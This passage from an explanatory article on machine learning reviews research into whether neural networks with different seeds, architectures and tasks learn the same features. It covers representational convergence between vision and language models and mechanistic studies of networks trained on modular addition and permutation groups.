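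Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training data. The models that could do more tasks had more similar representations than the weaker ones did. Better language models also had representations more similar to those of vision models. The researchers suggest three reasons for this convergence.

One is that few representations suit many tasks. If S₁ is the set of representations good enough for task 1, S₂ the set for task 2, and so on, a network that does N tasks needs a representation in

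S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ S_N

Adding a task can shrink the set of candidates that suit every task, but it can't enlarge it. Suppose there are a million candidates and a random tenth of them suit each task. About 100,000 suit one task, but only about ten suit all of five tasks. Real tasks overlap, and a new task with the same requirements as an old one rules out no more candidates. Still, predicting the next word in text from across the internet amounts to a great many tasks at once.

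Size may matter too. A small network may be unable to express the best representation, so two small networks can settle for different approximations. Larger networks, even with different architectures, are more likely to reach it. (This assumes that there is a best representation to reach.)

Huh and colleagues argue that training favours simple solutions, and that this bias grows stronger with network size. This is why, in their view, larger networks need not be less alike, even though they can fit the same data in more ways.

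If the hypothesis is right, seed variation should shrink as networks grow and take on more tasks. The unmatched units in Li and colleagues' networks are consistent with this, because those classifiers were small, had a single task and misclassified about 41% of photographs. The PolyPythias models, with ten seeds at each of five sizes, could be used to test the prediction about size.

Huh and colleagues also derive convergence mathematically for an idealized world. The world is a sequence of events, and each event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs drawn at random. In the best solution, multiplying its activations for observations *a* and *b* unit by unit and adding up the products gives, apart from a constant,

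log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability of drawing *a* and *b* as a nearby pair. If *a* and *b* each make up 10% of observations, independent draws would give that pair 1% of the time. If it actually occurs 4% of the time, the value is log 4, or about 1.39. These probabilities are the same for pictures as for descriptions, because each event has one of each. A network trained on pictures and a network trained on descriptions should therefore arrive at the same values. Their individual units could still differ, since rotating all the activations leaves these values unchanged.

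Real data don't meet the one-to-one condition. Huh and colleagues give the example that no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They found that more detailed captions produced better agreement with vision models, which fits the idea that missing information limits convergence. But agreement between language and vision models reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. Huh and colleagues left open whether this meant strong alignment plus noise or large differences still to explain, and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) questions how much of the apparent convergence remains after accounting for chance.

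Others object to the interpretation. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across text and images but argues that there is no reason to call the result Platonic. Huh and colleagues describe the endpoint in terms of a probability distribution over events, and a distribution isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on covariation can't determine which of several correlated properties a network represents. This is much the same problem as telling a fur detector from a dog detector.

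### Dimensions shared across networks and with brains

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, varied the seed, the architecture and the training task separately. They described each layer by its principal components, or dimensions, which are directions at right angles to one another, ranked by how much the activations vary along them. They then tried to predict the activations along each dimension from a weighted sum of another network's activations. They measured how well the other network shared the dimension by correlating the predicted and actual values on images left out of the fit. A dimension's universality score was the median of these correlations over all the other networks in the set.

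They then replaced the other networks with brain scans of eight people who had seen the same 872 photographs, which gave each dimension a brain similarity score. The last two columns below show the correlation between the two scores, before and after correcting for each dimension's rank among the principal components.

| What varied | Networks | Dimensions | Correlation | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
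| Seed | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training task | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Seed, without training | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

In all three trained sets, most dimensions had universality scores near zero, even when only the seed differed. A small group had high scores, and these dimensions were also the most similar to the brain. When Chen and Bonner reduced each trained network to its five or ten most universal dimensions, its overall similarity to the visual cortex rose slightly.

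Most dimensions weren't shared, but the universal ones tended to be among those with the most variation. A count of dimensions can therefore understate universality, because it gives a direction with hardly any activity the same weight as a major one. Some of the dimensions that weren't shared might be left over from the random initial weights.

The untrained networks also shared dimensions with one another, because photographs produce regular patterns even when they pass through random filters. These dimensions were much less similar to the brain than those of trained networks, despite the high correlation in the table. Near the output of the networks trained on different tasks, the 100 most universal dimensions grouped photographs by subject, such as food, sports and animals. Similarity between photographs on these dimensions correlated at 0.37 with similarity in the meaning of their captions.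 The correlation was 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions, and 0.05 for the most universal dimensions of untrained networks. Training evidently produced shared structure that the photographs and random filters alone did not.

Unlike Li and colleagues, Chen and Bonner found highly universal dimensions at every depth. Their method may explain some of the difference. They discarded information about where in the photograph a unit was responding, and they let the prediction draw on all layers of the other network. Both choices make it easier to find a match.

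*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) also found dimensions that recurred across architectures, objectives and training datasets, with no single design choice responsible. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in an object-recognition area of monkeys' brains (r = 0.74) and people's judgments about sets of three objects (r = 0.76).

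The similarity between networks and brains is probably the best evidence that some features don't depend on the details of a network's design. Brains have a very different architecture and learn in a different way, so neither architecture nor learning method is likely to explain what they share with networks. But the comparison isn't wholly independent. Huh and colleagues point out that researchers often try to build systems that imitate human performance, which could push networks toward humanlike representations.

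### What recurrence says about the task

In the four-way table that compares seeds with tasks, a task-fixed feature appears in every run on one task and in none on another. Most of the evidence above comes from studies that changed something other than the task. Li and colleagues changed only the seed, and proposed studying other architectures and training data in future work. Olah and colleagues mainly compared architectures. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in language models that differed in size and architecture, but all were trained to predict the next token.

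Chen and Bonner compared nine networks that had the same architecture but learned different tasks, such as classifying objects, recognizing how far an image had been rotated and solving jigsaw puzzles. They emphasize that the networks shared some dimensions despite the different tasks. This result belongs in the second row of the table, which points to the architecture, the optimizer or shared data. Their results with 19 architectures make a particular architecture an unlikely source. The photographs are a more likely source, since the networks in each set learned from similar ones. In a preliminary analysis, networks trained on separate collections of objects, faces and places also had strongly shared dimensions, so the source may be something common to natural photographs.

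Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, favour a similar explanation. They review evidence that networks with different architectures, objectives and data learn similar representations, and suggest that this similarity may ultimately come from structure in the data. Many kinds of images have similar statistics, for example, and word frequencies follow roughly the same law in many languages. But they also describe simplified cases where the similarity has other causes. Large networks with random features agree because averages over many such features approach fixed values, even if no features are learned. For deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear step between layers, a proof traces the similarity to the optimizer. Finding that two representations are alike is therefore not enough to establish the cause.

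The Platonic hypothesis has the same difficulty, because a preference for simple solutions may come partly from weight decay or another training setting rather than from the task. A more fundamental problem is that the hypothesis says the world fixes the features, provided that a network is trained on enough tasks to learn about the world. If networks reach the same representation whatever their objective, their features don't change with the task. Huh and colleagues accept that systems built for one narrow purpose might not converge.

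Supporters could reply that classifying objects and solving jigsaw puzzles both require a network to recognize shapes, so the shared dimensions may be like edge detectors, which any task with photographs needs. This is reasonable, but it means the tasks compared so far are too similar to decide the question. There is some evidence that the task can change a representation. Huh and colleagues found that the representations in CLIP, a family of vision models trained with captions, became less similar to those in language models after further training to classify ImageNet photographs. Their similarity score doesn't show which features changed.

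Chen and Bonner use the extreme example of counting the red pixels in an image to show that universality depends on which networks one compares. Networks trained on this task would all share a feature for redness that has little in common with ordinary vision models. The task would fix that feature, but only trivially, because counting red pixels requires detecting red. A better test would be to train some networks to count red pixels and others to classify objects, using the same photographs and architecture, and look for curve detectors in both. If curve detectors appeared only in the classifiers, under every seed, the task would be the best explanation. If they also appeared in the networks that count red pixels, the explanation would have to be the photographs, the architecture or the optimizer.

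## The case that the seed chooses among solutions

Unmatched units in image classifiers are hard to interpret, partly because nobody has a list of the features they could learn. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda avoided this problem by training small networks on group operations, a kind of arithmetic whose basic building blocks mathematicians have already listed. They could then check which building blocks each network had learned. The networks all seemed to use the same general method, but different networks used different building blocks.

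### Groups and their representations

Adding hours on a clock is a group operation. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. Addition modulo *n* does the same with the numbers from 0 to *n* − 1, so 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7.

More generally, a group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the same set. The operation is associative, so (ab)c = a(bc). One element, the identity, leaves the others unchanged, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers under addition modulo *n* form the cyclic group Cₙ, whose identity is 0. The group S₅ consists of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Combining two of them means carrying out one after the other, and the order matters, unlike in Cₙ.

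The network receives two elements, *a* and *b*, only as arbitrary labels and has to output their combination *ab*. Nothing in the input indicates that 3 comes between 2 and 4.

A representation, in the mathematical sense, assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. For Cₙ, the matrix for each number *x* can be a rotation by the angle 2πkx/n, where the whole number *k* is the frequency. Rotating by the angle for *a* and then by the angle for *b* gives the rotation for *a* + *b*, and full turns drop out just as multiples of *n* do. Frequencies *k* and *n* − *k* give the same rotations in opposite directions and count as one representation, so C₁₁₃ has 56 frequencies.

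An irreducible representation is one that can't be split into smaller independent blocks. Every representation of a finite group is a combination of irreducible ones. S₅ has seven, including a trivial one that assigns 1 to everything and is no use for the task. These are the other six:

| Name | Matrix size | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 × 1 | 1 if the rearrangement takes an even number of swaps, −1 if it takes an odd number |
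| Standard | 4 × 4 | The matrices that shuffle five coordinates, with one redundant dimension removed |
| Standard-sign | 4 × 4 | Standard multiplied by sign |
| 5a and 5b | 5 × 5 | Two separate representations |
| 6d | 6 × 6 | |

The list is complete by a theorem that the squares of the sizes must add up to the number of elements, since 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120.

### Combining elements by multiplying matrices

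Chughtai and colleagues proposed that a network can combine the elements of any finite group in three steps, using a representation ρ:

1. The embedding, which turns the input labels into activations, converts *a* and *b* to the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate answer *c*, the output layer multiplies ρ(ab) by ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of *c*, and takes the trace of the result (the sum of the numbers on its diagonal). This is the candidate's score, or logit.

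The trace of a *d* × *d* matrix in such a representation is at most *d*, and it equals *d* only for the identity matrix. If *c* is the right answer, abc⁻¹ is the identity element, so no other candidate can score higher. Others can tie if the representation gives several elements the same matrix, which is why the sign representation alone can't solve the task.

In modular addition, each matrix is a rotation. A rotation by the angle θ has cos θ twice on its diagonal, so its trace is 2cos θ, and the logit for *c* is

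2cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/n

For example, let *n* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, so the right answer is 1. These are the logits for two frequencies and their sum:

| Candidate *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 1.25 | −0.45 | −1.80 | −1.80 | −0.45 |
| *k* = 2 | −0.45 | 2.00 | −0.45 | −1.80 | 1.25 | 1.25 | −1.80 |
| Sum | 0.80 | 4.00 | 0.80 | −2.25 | −0.55 | −0.55 | −2.25 |

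Either frequency alone puts the right answer ahead by 0.75, but together they put it ahead by 3.20, because they give high scores to different wrong answers. With *n* = 113, the lead from a single frequency is only about 0.003. A network therefore benefits from using several frequencies, but it doesn't need all 56.

The hidden layer can multiply even though each neuron only adds up its inputs and replaces negative results with zero. The sign representation is the easiest case. Let *s* and *t* be the signs of *a* and *b*, each either 1 or −1. Four neurons can compute max(0, s + t), max(0, −s − t), max(0, s − t) and max(0, t − s). Adding the first pair and subtracting the second gives |s + t| − |s − t|, which equals 2st. Chughtai and colleagues found neurons of this kind in the S₅ network they studied most closely. For larger matrices, they think the hidden layer only approximates the product.

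That network had learned the sign and standard representations. Its embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible independent directions, matching the total number of entries in a 1 × 1 and a 4 × 4 matrix. Of its 128 hidden neurons, seven dealt with sign, 119 with standard, and two were never active. The traces of the two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and discarding everything else lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the product ρ(ab) for standard from the hidden layer instead raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, worse than random guessing.

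### What varied between runs

Chughtai and colleagues then trained networks on seven groups. Two were cyclic (C₁₁₃ and C₁₁₈), and two consisted of the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon (D₅₉ and D₆₁). The others were S₅, S₆ and A₅ (the 60 rearrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps). For each group, they trained four simple networks with one hidden layer and four one-layer transformers, each with a different seed. They also trained the simple network on S₅ with 50 seeds. Every training step used all the training examples, so the seed could not affect the order of the data.

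The results support weak universality. For every group and both architectures, the learned representations explained on average at least 93% of the variance in the embeddings and output weights. The traces explained 93% to 99% of the variance in the logits for the cyclic groups, but only 34% to 85% for S₅ and S₆. Chughtai and colleagues attribute this weaker fit to imperfect multiplication in the hidden layer. That is plausible, but the weaker fit leaves more room for another account of the permutation groups than of modular addition.

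Strong universality did much worse. These are the results for C₁₁₃:

| Seed | Frequencies in the transformer, in the order learned | Number of frequencies in the simple network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 | 13 |
| 2 | 43, 53, 52, 49 | 11 |
| 3 | 25, 56, 33, 19 | 15 |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 | 10 |

Only frequency 56 appeared in more than one of the four transformers, and it appeared in two. A researcher who had reverse-engineered the first transformer would have known how the others worked but almost nothing about which frequencies they used.

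The number of frequencies depended on the architecture as well as the seed. Transformers used far fewer than the simple networks, despite having more parameters. The learning rule can also affect the number. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that a modified rule produced networks that relied on more frequencies for addition modulo 31.

The order of learning also varied. On D₅₉, two of the simple networks learned the sign representation first, one learned it third, and one never learned it. On S₅, the networks consistently learned the sign representation early, but they didn't learn the larger representations in order of size.

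In the 50 runs on S₅, sign and standard were the most common representations. Standard-sign, 5a and 5b appeared less often and about equally, and 6d never appeared. Most networks learned two representations, but some learned more. This is neither a fixed outcome nor an even draw. The seed affects which representations a network gets, but some are much more likely than others. (Fifty runs without 6d don't show that it is impossible. If its true rate were 6%, there would still be about a 5% chance of never seeing it.)

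Standard was more common than standard-sign, even though Chughtai and colleagues note that standard-sign performs better for the same total size of weights, so the bias is not simply towards the best representation. The traces may explain why standard-sign performs better. The trace of standard is the number of objects left in place, minus one, so the right answer scores 4 and an answer that is off by one swap scores 2. With standard-sign, that wrong answer scores −2, and the best wrong answer scores only 1.

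But this advantage may disappear in a network that has already learned sign. If we add the trace of sign to that of either representation, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer scores 2. Since networks usually learn sign early, standard may often be no worse than standard-sign by the time the network learns either one. This makes it less puzzling that standard is more common, though it doesn't explain why.

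In the four-way table that compares seeds with tasks, these representations look most like features that the task influences but does not determine. Confirming this would require testing whether the proportions change on a second task where the same representations are useful, such as computing *aba*⁻¹ instead of *ab*, which Chughtai and colleagues suggest for future work.

### The Clock and the Pizza

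The networks discussed so far appear to use the same method with different features. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) argues that the method can differ too. It describes two algorithms in transformers trained on addition modulo 59. Both start by placing each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*.

The Clock algorithm adds the angles of the two inputs. This requires multiplying their coordinates, as in

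cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

Its logit for a candidate *c* is cos(w(a + b − c)), the same as in the matrix algorithm apart from the factor of 2.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two inputs instead. For all pairs with the same sum, the midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can read off the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. The midpoint lies at half the required angle or directly opposite. The network can double this angle using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Absolute values are easy for a layer that replaces negative numbers with zero. The logit is approximately

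|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On a 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5, 2 + 6 and 1 + 7 all give 8. The Clock algorithm favours 8 equally strongly in each case, but with the Pizza algorithm the strengths are 1, 0.87, 0.5 and 0. The last is 0 because 1 and 7 are opposite each other, which puts their midpoint at the centre of the circle, where all the lines cross.

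Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, so that a pair nearly opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced their example Pizza network to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three circles. Their example Clock network got every answer right with three circles.

To sort networks automatically, they measured how much the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference between *a* and *b*. Their measure runs from 0, when the difference accounts for all the variation in that logit, to 1, when it accounts for none. The Pizza example scored 0.17 and the Clock example 0.85.

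Most of the difference between Clocks and Pizzas in these experiments comes from the architecture rather than the seed. The Clock example had ordinary attention, while the Pizza example gave constant attention to both inputs. Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with an attention rate drawn at random between 0 (constant attention) and 1 (ordinary attention). Clocks were more common above a certain rate and Pizzas below it, and the boundary was higher for wider networks. The researchers attribute this pattern to attention being able to carry out the multiplication that a Clock needs, and to wider networks having more capable linear layers, which favour Pizzas.

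Every run had its own attention rate, so the experiment can't show how much the seed matters at a given setting. A smaller test, with ordinary attention and a width of 1,024, comes closer. Zhong and colleagues obtained a Pizza in it "after several tries", so the outcome evidently varied between runs with the same settings, but they don't report how often each algorithm appeared.

Only about a third of the successful one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles at all, and the share was between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers. In the rest, the numbers formed lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. These figures combine models with many different attention rates, so they are weak evidence about the effect of the seed alone.

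Yip, Agrawal and colleagues provide a better test in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024). They trained 151 networks with constant attention, changing only the seed, which set the initial weights and the division into training and test examples. According to their analysis, the input and output of each hidden neuron in a Pizza network should have the same main frequency. This was true of every neuron in 100 of the networks, and another 27 had fewer than ten exceptions among 512 neurons. The frequencies were spread roughly evenly over all possible values. So with the architecture fixed, much of the mechanism recurred across seeds while the frequencies changed.

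But even the labels are not entirely clear. The network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely works like a Pizza internally, but the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in its logits, compared with 86% for the Pizza formula. The Clock formula fits better because most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, which adds support for the right answer where the Pizza algorithm is weakest.

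Later researchers have contested both of these 2023 readings. Some explain the permutation networks by cosets (shifted copies of a smaller group inside the larger one). *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), for example, treats the different solutions to modular addition as versions of one algorithm.

### How a seed picks a frequency

The random initial embedding contains a little of every frequency, but usually only three to five survive training. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) investigated why. They took ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other initial weights and the choice of training data. The stronger a frequency was in the initial embedding, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. When they made one frequency much stronger than the rest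 before training, it survived nearly every time.

The initial embedding doesn't fully determine which frequencies survive, though, since runs from the same embedding could keep different ones. How quickly a frequency grows or shrinks in the first few steps also matters. Using this rate and the frequency's initial strength, a simple classifier predicted with 83.8% accuracy whether the frequency would survive. Ding and colleagues also found that larger embeddings retained more frequencies, and that networks needed three frequencies to bring the loss close to zero.

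Two papers explain part of this process mathematically. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) shows that the training dynamics of different frequencies separate from one another if the initial weights are small. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the analysis to other groups. They study an idealized two-layer network whose neurons square their inputs and which trains on every possible pair. For groups in which the order of combining elements doesn't matter, they prove that each neuron almost surely ends up with the single representation that was dominant in it at the start. The random initial weights therefore determine which representation each neuron learns, and all nontrivial representations are equally likely.

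### Why the choice of frequency is neutral

The argument below explains, without following training step by step, why frequencies should be equally likely. It is reasoning, not a result from these papers, though it is consistent with the theorem of He and colleagues. Let *n* be a prime number.

1. Choose a number *m* other than 0 and rename each number *x* as *mx* modulo *n*. With *n* = 7 and *m* = 3, the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 become 0, 3, 6, 2, 5, 1, 4.
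2. Addition still works under the new names, because m(a + b) = ma + mb. The task is therefore exactly the same.
3. A feature with frequency *k* in the new names has frequency *km* in the old ones, since k(mx) = (km)x. Because *n* is prime, a suitable *m* will turn any frequency into any other.
4. The initial weights for each number come from the same random distribution, so the renaming doesn't make any starting point more or less likely.

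Renaming the numbers can swap one frequency with another without changing anything that training depends on, so the two must be equally likely. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* uses the same kind of renaming to bring neurons of frequency 21 to period 1.

The argument assumes that the training examples include every pair or are a fresh random sample in each run. If every run uses the same sample, that sample might happen to favour certain frequencies.

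The frequencies that Chughtai and colleagues list for each network allow a rough check of whether some are more likely to be learned than others. If all 56 are equally likely, a network with three frequencies and a network with four should share about 0.2 on average (3 × 4/56). Over all six pairs of C₁₁₃ transformers, the expected total of shared frequencies is 1.3, and the actual total is 1. For the simple networks, the expected total is about 16 and the actual total is 14. Neither result suggests that any frequency is more likely than the others, which fits the even spread that Yip and colleagues found in a much larger set of runs.

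However, the frequencies within a single network seem to be related. In the simple networks' lists, 27 of the 49 entries have their double in the same list (counting *k* and 113 − *k* as the same), compared with about 10 for a random choice. These may be doubled frequencies like those that Yip and colleagues found supporting the Pizza algorithm. Renaming the numbers can't create or remove this doubling relation, because doubling *km* gives the same result as multiplying 2*k* by *m*. So individual frequencies can vary freely with the seed while training still favours certain combinations, which a frequency-by-frequency comparison of the networks would miss.

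When *n* isn't prime, some frequencies aren't interchangeable. On C₁₁₈, for example, no renaming can turn an even frequency into an odd one. An even frequency gives *x* and *x* + 59 the same matrix, so a network with only even frequencies couldn't tell them apart. The task therefore requires at least one odd frequency, but it doesn't determine which. All eight networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on this group had at least one.

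The representations of S₅ aren't interchangeable either. The only renamings of its elements that preserve the group operation amount to renumbering the five objects, and these leave every trace unchanged, so none of them turns standard into standard-sign or 6d. Unequal counts on S₅ therefore give information about the task, the architecture or the optimizer that unequal counts of frequencies on C₁₁₃ would not.

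A₅ falls in between. It has two 3 × 3 representations, which a renaming swaps, and they appeared in seven and six of the eight A₅ networks. S₆ fits less well. It has a renaming that pairs each of its two unnamed 5 × 5 representations with either standard or standard-sign. All four transformers learned 5b, one of the unnamed two, and none learned standard or standard-sign. If 5b and its partner were equally likely, the chance of this would be at most 1 in 16. The result could be luck, or the four runs may have shared a sample of training examples that favoured 5b.

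A McDonald-Kreitman test of networks would need a neutral class of variation, and the choice of frequency on a prime cyclic group is a good candidate. Unlike reordering units, changing the frequency changes which features a network has, but it shouldn't affect how well the network performs, just as a synonymous mutation shouldn't affect fitness. However, this neutrality comes from an exact symmetry of the task, and few tasks outside mathematics have one.

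Even where there is a symmetry, the seed can determine which options a network learns only if the network can do without some of them. Curves in photographs occur at every orientation, so the orientations of curve detectors may be roughly interchangeable, like the frequencies in modular addition. But the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues studied in InceptionV1 covered all the orientations. If a network needs all of them, the seed can affect little except perhaps where the boundaries between detectors fall. The seed can affect much more in modular addition, because three or four frequencies out of 56 are enough.

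## The case that one abstract algorithm underlies the solutions

Two networks that add modulo 113 with different frequencies have different features, but they seem to add in the same way. People who hold the third position think most differences between runs are like this. The evidence comes from the same small networks as before, starting with a disagreement over what the permutation networks do.

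### Cosets in the permutation networks

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated Chughtai and colleagues' experiment with the same architecture, training 128 networks on S₅ and 100 on S₆, but came to a different conclusion. They found that the neurons sort the rearrangements into cosets, and they found no evidence that the networks multiply matrices, apart from the 1 × 1 matrices for sign.

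A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. For example, 24 of the rearrangements in S₅ leave the object in place 5 where it is. They form a subgroup because doing two of them in a row still leaves that object in place. Multiplying every element of a subgroup by the same element of the larger group gives a coset. Following each of the 24 rearrangements with a swap of places 1 and 5, for instance, gives the 24 that move the object in place 5 to place 1. There are five such cosets, one for each place where that object can end up, and every element of S₅ belongs to exactly one. Multiplying on the other side sorts the rearrangements by which object ends up in place 5.

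One neuron that Stander and colleagues describe checks whether the combination *ab* moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Here *b* comes first. It moves the object from place 5 to some place *p*, and the check succeeds if *a* then moves the object in place *p* to place 1. The neuron adds a number for *a* to a number for *b*:

| Place *p* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number for *a*, if it moves the object in place *p* to place 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
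| Number for *b*, if it moves the object in place 5 to place *p* | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If *p* is the same for both, the numbers cancel, and otherwise the sum is positive or negative. The neuron replaces negative sums with zero, so the network also needs a partner neuron with all the signs reversed. When either neuron fires, *ab* does not move the object from place 5 to place 1. The network can identify any rearrangement in S₅ with 25 such checks, one for each pair of places.

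S₅ has only 156 subgroups, so Stander and colleagues could compare every neuron with all of them. For each subgroup, they added up the variance of the neuron's input within each coset and divided by the overall variance. A score near zero means the neuron's input is almost the same for all members of a coset. Over 99% of neurons scored below 1 for some subgroup, and most of those scored below one millionth. Removing the neurons that scored 1 or more left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

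The logit evidence from Chughtai and colleagues fits both accounts. A network that adds up coset checks in effect counts how many cosets *ab* shares with a candidate *c*, which is the number of objects that the two rearrangements send to the same place. The trace of the standard representation equals that count minus one, so the logits would follow the trace even if the network never multiplied matrices.

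To test their account further, Stander and colleagues altered the trained networks. Swapping the embeddings of *a* and *b* cut accuracy to about 1%. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution cut it to 0%, but reversing both left it at 100%, as expected if only cancellation matters. They also made the neurons output the absolute value of their input, which makes partner neurons unnecessary. The loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which they say the matrix account doesn't predict.

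Exchanging the embeddings is the weaker test because the order of *a* and *b* matters in S₅, so the exchange would damage almost any method. The absolute-value test is more specific, but many methods that rely on cancellation might pass it.

### Checking an explanation with a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, made the same alterations to a network that they knew the coset account could not describe, and the results went in the same direction as before. Passing these tests is therefore only weak evidence for an explanation, although failing them could have shown that it was wrong.

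Wu and colleagues think both earlier accounts describe individual neurons correctly but leave out how the neurons work together. The matrices of the standard representation of S₅ move vectors in a four-dimensional space. That space contains five evenly spaced vectors that each matrix only rearranges among themselves, just as a permutation rearranges five objects. For S₄, the corresponding vectors point to the corners of a tetrahedron. Wu and colleagues call such a set a ρ-set, after the symbol for the representation. Their proposed circuit has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of vectors in the set, including a vector paired with itself, which means at least 25 neurons for the standard representation of S₅.

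Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's dependence on one of its inputs comes from a ρ-set exactly when that dependence both belongs to a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues observed, and is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues observed.

The number of pairs may also explain why standard appeared more often than standard-sign in Chughtai and colleagues' 50 runs on S₅. The smallest ρ-set for standard-sign has ten vectors, so its full circuit needs 100 neurons, most of a layer of 128, compared with 25 for standard. According to Wu and colleagues, representations with smaller ρ-sets appeared more often in those runs. The representation a network learns still depends on the seed, but those that need fewer neurons are more likely.

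To check how complete their explanation was, Wu and colleagues turned it into a proof that a given network is accurate:

1. Build an idealized version of the trained network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much its right answer outscores its best wrong answer.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how far the trained network's scores can depart from the idealized ones.
4. Count an input pair as proven if the lead in step 2 is larger than the limit in step 3.

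One could instead run the network on all 14,400 pairs of inputs, which requires no understanding of it. A proof is evidence of understanding only if it takes less work than that. In the idealized network, the score of a candidate *c* depends only on a⁻¹cb⁻¹, so if the network answers correctly for one pair, it does so for all of them, and step 2 needs to check only one. The whole proof took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair.

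Wu and colleagues applied this to 100 networks they trained on S₅ from random starting weights. The ρ-set explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and nothing for about half. A similar proof based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network, although nearly all were fully accurate.

A successful proof is strong evidence for an explanation, but a failed one is much weaker evidence against it. Turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues accept that theirs may have made the coset proof too pessimistic. When the proof for their own explanation failed, they could often find out why. In 45 of the networks, the weights departed visibly from the proposed circuit. Some had no neurons for certain pairs of vectors. Others did not project all the pairs onto the same direction, and these had higher loss and larger weights, which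 suggests that training had settled on an inferior solution.

The unified account is a partial success for the third position. It replaces two explanations with one but doesn't cover every seed. All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined had neurons with both of the properties reported earlier, but only about half combined them as the account requires.

### From cosets to approximate cosets

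Cosets don't help with addition modulo a prime number, because the group's only subgroups are the whole group and the identity by itself. Each coset is therefore either the whole group or a single number. A complete ρ-set circuit is also impractical. The smallest set of points that the rotations permute is a ring of *n* points, so with *n* = 59 there are 59², or 3,481, pairs. The networks in these experiments typically have 512 or 1,024 neurons in a layer, so they can at best approximate such a circuit.

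In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose an approximate method based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which makes it possible to identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Each list is a coset, and only 10 is on both. There is always exactly one shared number because the range contains 91 numbers, which is 7 × 13, and 7 and 13 have no common divisor greater than 1.

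McCracken and colleagues first expected networks to use the theorem itself whenever *n* has suitable factors. But the networks often learned only one frequency that matched a factor and several that didn't. Neurons with matching frequencies behaved much like the rest, so the researchers loosened the idea of a coset to cover both kinds of neuron.

They start from what they call a simple neuron. Its input is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, both with the same frequency *k*:

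cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ), where w = 2πk/n

The phases φ and ψ determine where the waves peak. The neuron's output weights form another wave of the same frequency, with phase φ + ψ, so a neuron that responds most strongly to certain values of *a* and *b* contributes most to the output for their sum.

If *n* = 66, a wave with frequency 11 that peaks at 0 has a value of exactly 1 at 0, 6, 12 and 18, because every step of 6 is a full turn. These numbers belong to one coset, and the neuron responds to them identically. If *n* = 67, a step of 6 falls just short of a full turn, so the values are 1, 0.996, 0.982 and 0.961, and the neuron responds to the numbers almost identically. An approximate coset is a set of numbers reachable from a starting point in a limited number of such steps forwards or backwards.

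The proposed algorithm, the approximate Chinese remainder theorem, is then:

1. Choose some frequencies at random, with their number growing in proportion to the logarithm of *n*.
2. For each frequency, have simple neurons with different phases pick out approximate cosets that contain the answer.
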